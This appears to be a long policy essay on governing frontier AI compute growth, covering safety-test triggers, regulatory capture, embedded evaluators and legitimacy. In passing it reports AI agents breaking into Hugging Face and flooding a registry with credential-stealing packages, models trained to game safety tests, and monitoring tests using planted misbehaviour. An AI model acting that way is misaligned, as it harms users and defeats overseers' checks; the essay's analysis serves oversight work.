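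Cod trawlers' catch rates can stay high while the cod stock shrinks, just as developers can learn to pass a safety benchmark while their models become less safe. Canada's choice of limit for 1989 also suggests that a legislature could override the schedule for a developer that kept failing its milestones.

A rate-setter could test a milestone schedule in simulations before adopting it, as fisheries scientists now test catch rules on simulated fish populations. The scientists feed each rule false or noisy data and discard any rule under which the simulated stock collapses too often. The Whaling Commission's scientists helped to develop this method, and the Commission accepted their new catch formula in 1994, but it has never used the formula to set commercial catches because its moratorium remains in force. Simulations of a milestone schedule could include certifiers who make correlated mistakes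 and developers who retake tests. These simulations would be less reliable than the fisheries ones, since biologists know roughly how fast fish breed, but nobody has a comparable model of how safety research reduces risk.

The sloping formula is easier to borrow. The law could raise g gradually as the catch rate rose from 90% to 99%, instead of awarding the whole monitoring step at 95%. This would avoid a sudden jump like the one the EU's emissions reserve used to have.

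### When a milestone is fit to be a trigger

Certifiers can measure how often a test gives false passes by running it on systems they have deliberately made unsafe and counting how many pass. If the test failed 29 such systems in a row, they could be 95% confident that its false-pass rate was below 10%. To show that the rate was below 1%, they would need about 300. This works only if the deliberate flaws resemble the ones that arise by accident, so different teams should design them.

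Two groups of certifiers should also reach the same verdict when they examine the same systems separately. If they agreed no more often than TASTE's researchers did, a developer's permitted growth would depend too much on which group examined its systems.

The test should also predict later behaviour. Certifiers could check this by running it on older models and comparing the results with how those models are known to have behaved. For example, a monitoring test that would have passed OpenAI's safeguards just before its agents broke into Hugging Face would be a poor trigger for allowing more growth. A developer that scores much higher on a public test than on a secret version has probably trained its systems for the test.

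The monitoring milestone seems closest to meeting these conditions. Testers can plant as many forbidden actions as they like, and companies are starting to collect relevant data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company oversees its AI agents, and Anthropic wants outside evaluators to verify that measure. Hidden goals are harder to test because a goal that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Carry-over will be the hardest to establish because the model that matters most is always one that hasn't been trained yet.

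A safety test can be useful before it is good enough to justify faster growth. If monitors miss half the planted misbehaviour, that is strong evidence of a problem, even if a perfect score would be weak evidence of safety. The rate-setter could therefore let failed tests lower the permitted growth rate at first, and let passes raise it only once a test had a record of catching planted failures.

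## Whether the body can be independent of the developers it relies on for information

A body that adjusts the growth allowance using safety tests, loss records and compute counts will get most of this evidence from the companies whose growth it limits. Even if it is legally free to set a figure they dislike, it may set the one they want because they decided what evidence it saw.

### How regulators come to serve the firms they regulate

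The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule may be worth a lot of money to each of a few firms while costing each member of the public very little, so the firms lobby hard and the public hardly notices. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

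Firms sometimes want a stricter rule. Stigler thought established firms often wanted regulators to keep out newcomers, and pointed out that the American airline regulator had not allowed any new major carrier since 1938. If each company's ceiling depended on its past compute, a leading AI developer would have reason to inflate that compute, and might also welcome a low g because no newcomer could then overtake it. A low g, like a suspiciously high one, could therefore be a sign of capture.

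Stigler described firms that win influence with money, votes and jobs, but a regulator can also side with an industry without getting anything in return. After the 2008 financial crisis, the law professor James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials favour an industry because they admire its people, know them socially or identify with them.

Another law professor, Wendy Wagner, wrote about information capture in 2010. A firm can withhold data, or it can supply so much that nobody else has time to make sense of it. Wagner and two colleagues later studied 90 American rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had submitted about four-fifths of the comments and public-interest groups about 4%. Bank regulators depended on banks' information in much the same way when they let banks calculate their own risks.

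These problems need different remedies. A ban on job offers does not stop an official from favoring the developers out of admiration, and even an incorruptible official can have bad data.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts what would count as capture in American AI policy, which companies were influencing policy and how they did it. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned industry's influence over academics, nine its control of information, and seven the deference it receives because of its high status. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, or to rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

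Seventeen interviews can show which kinds of influence experts notice, but not how often companies succeed in using them. The interviews probably also understate the problem of companies withholding information, because a lobbying campaign is much easier to notice than a test result that a company never shared.

### What a rate-setter can learn without asking

| What the rate-setter needs to know | Evidence that does not come from developers | What developers could still hide |
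|---|---|---|
| How many chips each developer has | Sales records from chip and server makers, customs data | Chips bought through intermediaries or rented abroad |
| The size of each training run | Power use and satellite images of data centres | What the chips were doing |
| How fast algorithms are improving | Published papers, openly available models, repeat experiments | Unpublished methods |
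| What unreleased models can do | Very little before a leak or an accident | Almost everything |

Stocks of chips are the easiest to count because so few companies make the best ones. A government could require those companies to report every large sale, and developers would not need to cooperate.

The size of a training run is harder to estimate from power records. A site that draws 200 megawatts can power roughly 140,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, as many as Grok 4's training took. But a developer might get anywhere between 30% and 50% of top speed, which puts the total between 3.6 and 6 × 10^26. The high estimate is about 1.7 times the low one, a bigger gap than a year's growth at g = 1.6. The chips might also have spent the 100 days serving customers instead of training a model. The body could therefore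 use power records to detect a run ten times over the limit, but not one that was 20% over.

Outsiders can tell little about unreleased models, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, public data do not confirm whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 FLOP to train the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in. California's incident-reporting law applies only to models trained with more compute than that, so the public cannot tell whether the law covered this model.

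### Verified compute disclosures

The developer's own records would close much of this gap, if someone could check them. Under Larsen and Dean's plan for independently audited disclosures, each company would keep a database of every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, when the job ran, and who ran it. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data, along with links to the agent that started the job and any further jobs it launched. For customer jobs, it would record the model and the amount of text processed, and keep the transcript unless the customer had a no-retention agreement.

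The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sort the jobs by purpose. In one example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to research on more capable AI, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is unused because chips are idle or broken. Companies might publish such figures every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects they had classed as harmless.

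Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures in documents that carry penalties for lying. They would begin with the safety frameworks that California requires of frontier developers and move as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial disclosures. Directors who might be held responsible for a false number would have a strong reason to check it themselves.

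A growth allowance would need slightly different numbers from the same database. The auditor would have to add up all the jobs that went into one model and convert chip-hours into FLOP. The links between jobs should help the auditor get from the main run to the experiments and data generation around it.

Larsen and Dean think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown without the extra auditing that their 6% error estimate assumes. At g = 1.6, understating a run by 6% would gain a developer about six weeks of growth, which a rate-setter could tolerate. However, Larsen and Dean published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. Even perfect disclosures would leave the rate-setter uncertain about algorithmic gains and unreleased capabilities, and it could trust them only as much as it trusted the auditor.

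### How the FAA came to depend on Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could demand any document from Boeing, but it still certified the 737 MAX without understanding the flight-control system that later caused two crashes.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. These employees used to report directly to the FAA, but under an arrangement Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. At first the FAA kept responsibility for about two-thirds of the 737 MAX's certification plans, but by late 2016 it had delegated almost nine in ten to Boeing.

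The system, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving its horizontal tail. In the original design it worked only at high speed, could move the tail by 0.6 degrees, and needed two different kinds of reading to activate. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees based on a single sensor's reading. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

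The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing never sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change that made MCAS more powerful. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Those officials had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, believing it was still the weaker version.

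In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A House of Representatives investigation found that some of the Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA knew about this, but found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

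A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe the day after, both before the FAA did. Missing information therefore explains the FAA's original approval of the MAX better than its decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash, when it had its own estimate of the risk.

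An international review panel concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging on other matters. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary, however, considered the system of delegation sound. It may well be sound for routine checks, but Boeing had a large say in what counted as routine, and it presented MCAS as a minor change to an old aircraft.

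A rate-setter could make the same mistake. Its staff might study a developer's training method and approve the planned run, and the developer might then change the method halfway through and call the change minor. The FLOP count would still be correct, but the staff would not know that the model was far more capable than the one they had assessed.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who checks designs on the agency's behalf, made it illegal for managers to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. These reforms helped, but in 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing, which still employed these people, could still retaliate against them through their salaries and layoff rankings.

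After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 a month. It put more inspectors in Boeing's factories, and in October 2025 it raised the cap to 42. This is one of the closest precedents for a regulator controlling a company's growth on safety grounds. The cap was easy to enforce because finished aircraft are easy to count. But to decide when to raise it, the FAA had to judge the quality of Boeing's work, partly from Boeing's own data.

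### The dispute over embedded evaluators

AI developers are starting to let in the embedded evaluators that Amodei called for in September 2026. He named METR as an example, and six METR employees began working at Anthropic in October, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The case for embedding evaluators inside developers is strong. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only the finished model cannot catch problems that arise during development, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His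 Models*, 2026). Embedded evaluators could be the only independent source of information on algorithmic gains and unreleased models for the body setting the allowance.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the evaluators would not stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, and how much. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who do similar work alongside the staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and evaluators who earn as much will probably owe their salaries to people with a stake in the company. Karpf expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

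Karpf also quotes SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes that METR has only about 35 staff, and quotes METR's own statement that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to a foundation whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the foundation intended the money for METR, but concedes that this is unproven.

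METR replies that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, and discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. It seems to have plenty of other donors, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months (METR's *Updates*, August 2026). Companies and safety officials respond to complaints about personal ties by saying that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026).

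METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its funding rules are. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research and wrote that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report called a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward finding for a company calling for a slowdown (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

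METR has been willing to embarrass Anthropic so far. The comparison with Arthur Andersen is a little unfair, because METR is a charity that takes no fees, while Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting. The complaint about revocable access is much harder to answer. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions (Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can redact the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could at least tell readers about the redactions. Anthropic said they were meant to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep it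 confidential.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in the independence standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but none about recent jobs or pending offers. One person who worked on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". The scientific journal *PNAS* requires authors to declare interests from the previous four years.

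Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make these problems worse. The draft, which Politico published in October, would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His prediction assumes that developers would choose and pay their evaluators, as Enron chose and paid its auditor. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators. It would also have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

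Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the language that would override state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Stanton reports that by the end of November Amodei was warning that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself. His warning partly answers Karpf's complaint that he wants the industry to police itself, though the test will be whether Anthropic supports a law that gives evaluators rights the company cannot withdraw.

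### Remedies and what they would fix

The best-supported remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements as a check. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but a law on compute could copy all of them.

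Developers could fund the body through a levy. This would be cheap, since a hundred assessors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. If developers paid a fee on every operation they ran, the rate-setter would collect more money whenever it raised g, so Congress should instead fix the total and divide it among the developers. A levy would not protect the agency from political pressure by a president who can dismiss its head.

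A salary of $500,000 would compete with the junior jobs that Karpf describes, whereas the ordinary US federal scale stops just under $200,000. No agency could match what developers offer their best researchers, so limits on changing jobs would still matter. The evidence on the revolving door is more mixed than Karpf suggests. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted noticeably more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who left for firms that defend companies against the agency had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to advertise their skill.

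In a field this small, a long ban on working for developers afterwards would deter good people from joining the agency. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they work for a bank they have supervised, and an AI agency could impose the same wait on full pay. Its assessors should also have to report any job discussion with a developer at once and stop working on that developer's case.

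Legal rights to data matter most for the rate-setter, because companies could otherwise revoke its access. Legislators need to draft these rights carefully, as the EU's existing duty to report serious incidents shows. LawAI explains that the definition of a serious incident comes from rules for finished AI systems and arguably excludes cyberattacks that cause no physical damage. It is also unclear how far the duty covers models used only internally. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to European regulators, but apparently not an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials.

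LawAI recommends that California attach its reporting duty to the developer instead of to models above a certain size, and let officials compel records and testimony. A compute law should include both, and should also require developers to report any change in training method after approval. The FAA did not get the equivalent information about changes to MCAS. But the right to ask for data is of limited use if the agency's staff don't know what to ask for.

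A shared outlook between assessors and developers is the hardest problem to legislate against, and legal authority does not solve it. In 2009 David Beim of Columbia University examined how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Its supervisors had all the legal powers that Karpf wants for AI evaluators, but Beim found that they still deferred too much to the banks. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, limits how long each may stay at one site. An AI agency could rotate its assessors every year or two, though they would lose some of the knowledge they had built up of each company's systems.

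It would also help if the agency sent two rival teams, chosen by lot, to estimate a developer's algorithmic gains separately, and paid a bonus to a team that found a serious error in the other's work. The agency would have to check the teams for ties to the developer's competitors as well as to the developer. Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the forum's standard would require disclosure of a stake like this but would not bar it. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing product join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. Employees of frontier developers could likewise advise on g but not vote on it.

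The last remedy is to give seats to representatives of the public. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1991 that public-interest groups should see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with firms, and be able to sue firms as the regulator can. They regarded access to information as essential. A member who could read only the redacted version of METR's assessment would have to trust either METR or Anthropic, and would add little to the decision on g.

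None of this would reveal a training method that a developer had concealed, but the rate-setter could discourage concealment by assuming fast progress wherever a developer refused to provide evidence. Under the guide for g suggested earlier, a developer who showed that its algorithms were improving threefold a year would get a g of 1.6, while one who showed nothing might be treated as improving sixfold and get 1.13. Developers would then hurry to produce evidence of slow progress, so the assessors would need to look hardest for what that evidence left out.

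## Who has the right to set the rate

People could fairly ask what right a rate-setter had to choose for them, even if it had excellent data, was independent of the developers and chose a sensible growth factor. The rate would limit what a few companies may train, but it would also affect how much danger everyone else lives with and how long they wait for the benefits of better AI. About four-fifths of those people live outside the United States and China.

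Political theorists call the right to make such decisions legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish institutions that have the right to rule from those that people merely believe have it. Legitimacy is also different from effectiveness. If a body is legitimate, people have a reason to comply even when they dislike a particular decision. This matters for g because hardly anyone will agree with the figure every year.

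### Legitimacy from participation and from results

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) finds two sources of democratic legitimacy in Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Government by the people provides input legitimacy, because people should obey rules that come from their own preferences. Government for the people provides output legitimacy, because people should obey decisions that serve their common interest and solve problems they could not solve alone.

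Input legitimacy is hard to achieve across borders. A unanimity rule lets one objector block any solution. If a majority decides instead, the minority needs some reason to trust the majority, and Scharpf thinks this takes a shared identity and a sense of common fate. Americans mostly accept being outvoted by other Americans, but they have no such bond with Chinese voters. A world vote for g = 1.2 would therefore have little legitimacy in whichever country lost, even if the count were fair.

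Output legitimacy depends on results. Scharpf later gave it priority, arguing that government exists to solve problems that individuals and markets cannot. Even a successful compute rate-setter would struggle to prove that it had done so, because if g is low enough to prevent a disaster, critics can say that the disaster would never have happened. Participation therefore matters more for a rate-setter than for most technical bodies.

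Decisions also affect people who had no part in them. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put French people out of work even though French voters had no say in them. An American growth factor would similarly affect the risks French people face.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane reject the view, which many governments would hold, that an international body is legitimate if states have consented to it. They argue that a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on, and that a weak state that would suffer badly by staying out has not consented freely. Even a democracy's consent is only weakly connected to its voters, who choose a government, which appoints a delegate, who approves a budget for officials the voters have never heard of.

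They still presume that a global body needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. They also set three conditions. The body must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better. And it must have integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals. An institution can fall short on one of these conditions and remain legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

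An institution can be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the World Bank, which was much more accountable to its biggest donors than to the people its loans affected. They therefore want outsiders to have enough information to challenge both an institution's decisions and whom it answers to. If an institution persistently withholds that information, they presume it is illegitimate.

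A compute rate-setter would find this last requirement difficult to meet, because some of its evidence would help rivals go faster. It could publish its reasoning and let a few cleared outsiders check the sensitive evidence, but everyone else would have to trust those outsiders.

### Judging the four candidates

A treaty between the United States and China would have a good claim to Americans' compliance, because their elected senators would have to approve it. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the Chinese government's signature would add little input legitimacy, since Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out. But it would make the treaty much more beneficial, because a limit without China restrains much less. People in other countries would live under a rate that two governments chose. The best reply is that they already live with a pace that a few companies chose, which is surely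 worse. I find this convincing if the treaty restrains only the two countries that sign it, but much less so if they then threaten to withhold chips from any country that exceeds their rate.

An international agency has the best claim in principle because it could give every country a voice. But voters would have little direct control over its staff, and the states that paid for it or supplied the chips might dominate it, as donors dominated the World Bank. Supporters can reply that elected governments would appoint its board and could publish its votes. Still, an agency that only counts compute needs far less legitimacy than one that sets the growth rate, g, because counting doesn't require choosing between people's interests.

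National regulators have the strongest claim to authority over their own citizens, who can vote, comment on draft rules and go to court. Foreigners can do little of this, but a limit on American training mostly protects them from a risk, and they have no right to insist that American companies build bigger models. So a regulator that set the rate too high would wrong people abroad more clearly than one that set it too low. A network of regulators would have as much right to set the rate in each member country as that country's own regulator, provided that national legislatures could actually refuse the common maximum.

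An industry consortium has the weakest claim to set the rate. Its members answer to shareholders, and Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause raises doubts about integrity, even if the company had reasons. Companies don't need the public's permission to train smaller models, and they are entitled to slow down as far as the law lets them. But a consortium that announced g = 2 would also be deciding for everyone else that the risk at g = 2 was acceptable, which it has no right to do.

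### Whether experts should choose the figure

One reason to leave the rate, g, to experts is that few voters could say how fast algorithms are improving. Another is that politicians might raise g before an election. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, note Scharpf's point that all advanced democracies justifiably delegate some decisions, including those on central banking and technical administration.

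Others hold that choosing how much risk to accept is a political decision. Suppose experts agree that raising g from 1.6 to 2 would add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and would also bring forward medical advances that save 6 million lives. (Both numbers are invented.) With 8 billion people alive, the extra risk equals 24 million expected deaths, four times as many as the advances would prevent. A 75-year-old with cancer might still reasonably prefer a g of 2, while someone who cares about future generations might think 24 million greatly understates the loss, and neither would be making a technical mistake.

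Both sides are right about part of the decision. This favours the central-bank arrangement, in which politicians set a measurable goal and experts choose the growth rate g most likely to meet it. If legislators asked only for "acceptable risk", the experts would be deciding what was acceptable.

### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer. Their people would share in a catastrophe and would wait longer for better models under a low g, but they may have no vote on either. Their preferences may also differ from those of American voters. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than felt negative. That doesn't tell us what pace they would choose, but even if most Americans want to slow down, they can't speak for people elsewhere. Xi's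 offer to share open-source AI with developing countries may well appeal to those countries more than a limit would.

These countries can talk about AI at the United Nations. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). All 193 member states could attend the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Within about six weeks of that session, frontier AI executives joined G7 leaders at their summit in Évian (Brookings, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The Dialogue cannot set binding rules and most countries are not in the G7, so neither meeting gave most of the world's governments any control over the pace.

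Latecomers have a further complaint if each country gets its own baseline, because a common growth factor would preserve the ranking of countries, as it would among developers in a consortium. If India's largest training run were a hundredth the size of America's, India would have to wait almost ten years at g = 1.6 before it was allowed a run that America may make today.

A common ceiling largely answers this complaint, because India could catch up as soon as it could afford the chips. The leading countries would reply that they paid for their position and that more countries at the frontier means more places where an accident could happen. The second is a serious safety argument, but countries that make it while keeping their own lead should expect others to doubt their motives. Their argument would be more credible if they shared what their larger models could do.

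### Government standards and the case against them

On 16 September 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" in a letter to Senate leaders, available on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories say that companies have repeatedly released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They add that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose. They also want independent audits and want states to remain free to go further than Congress.

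The letter does not mention compute growth, but its argument about who should decide also applies to g. The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank. They also include Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose organizations have their own plans for slowing AI down. The letter makes a good case against letting companies write the rules, but says little about whether the government would write them well.

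Some people would rather that nobody had this power. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, made a strong case for this view in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that proposals to license and monitor AI models would leave the most powerful models with governments and a few large companies, while the public got restricted versions. Those with full access could then use their enormous advantage to stay in control. Howard thought society would be safer if many people could use the technology and help defend against its misuse.

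A growth allowance is less open to this objection than licensing, because it restrains the largest developers and leaves small ones alone. But if governments exempted their own military projects, they would create the concentration of power that Howard feared. A rate-setter with wide discretion could also time its cuts to hurt one company. These are good reasons to refuse military exemptions and keep the discretion narrow. But the public wouldn't be free to choose without a rate-setter either, because the heads of a few companies would decide how fast to go. Howard's defenders could answer that those companies at least compete with each other, whereas nobody can switch to a rival regulator.

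### What the public wants

Most Americans say they want AI to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
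| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
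| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

Wording probably explains much of the gap between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls, which were about a week apart. Quinnipiac described stopping and slowing down as temporary steps for safety, which makes them easier to support. CBS offered them without a reason, and only 41% of Republicans chose either. Earlier that month, 68% of voters had backed a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

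None of the five polls asked about compute or a growth rate. Both g = 4 and g = 1.2 would count as slowing down from the current trend. The polls give politicians some authority to act, but they don't help much with choosing the figure.

Voters may not care enough to hold anyone to it, either. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who signed the coalition letter. Voters of both parties agreed that the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but they ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

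Polls on whom people trust are harder to interpret. The polling company Verasight found that Americans trust the government about twice as much as they trust Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

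Americans seem to want the government rather than companies to regulate AI, but they doubt that it will do so well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a survey from 17–23 February on people's confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Of 5,119 adults, 67% distrusted the government and 59% distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). When AP-NORC asked in September which party would handle AI better, 39% said they could trust neither, more than chose either party (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

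The public trusts international bodies more than one might expect. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the research organization RAND in March and April 2025, which asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those people may have distrusted every option. The question was also about running AI systems, which is a different job from limiting their growth.

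Americans who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found in parallel surveys that Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most and the rival government least. The public in each country would therefore distrust half the members of a joint US-Chinese council from the start.

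Neither the United States nor China is widely trusted abroad to regulate AI effectively. Across 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 37% trusted the United States to do so, 27% trusted China, and 53% trusted the European Union. Among countries outside the European Union, the median for the EU was still 48%. The EU has the fewest frontier developers of the three, so it may have the least to gain from a particular g, but it also has the least power to enforce one.

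### Ways to obtain consent

Congress could vote on a growth rate proposed by another body. Under a 1990 law on closing military bases, an independent commission drew up a list of closures. If the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list within 45 days. All four lists took effect, even though members of Congress hate losing bases in their districts. The same procedure would work for the growth rate, but Congress's failure to object is a weak form of consent, and the president could veto a resolution of disapproval. Congress could let cuts to the rate take effect unless it objected, and require a vote in favour before any increase.

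The hard part is deciding how much each country's vote should count. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy, under which a law is illegitimate if people have equal votes on it but unequal stakes in it. For compute, how to weight the votes depends on which stakes we count. The United States has far more money at stake than Indonesia, but an Indonesian has as much to lose in a global catastrophe as an American.

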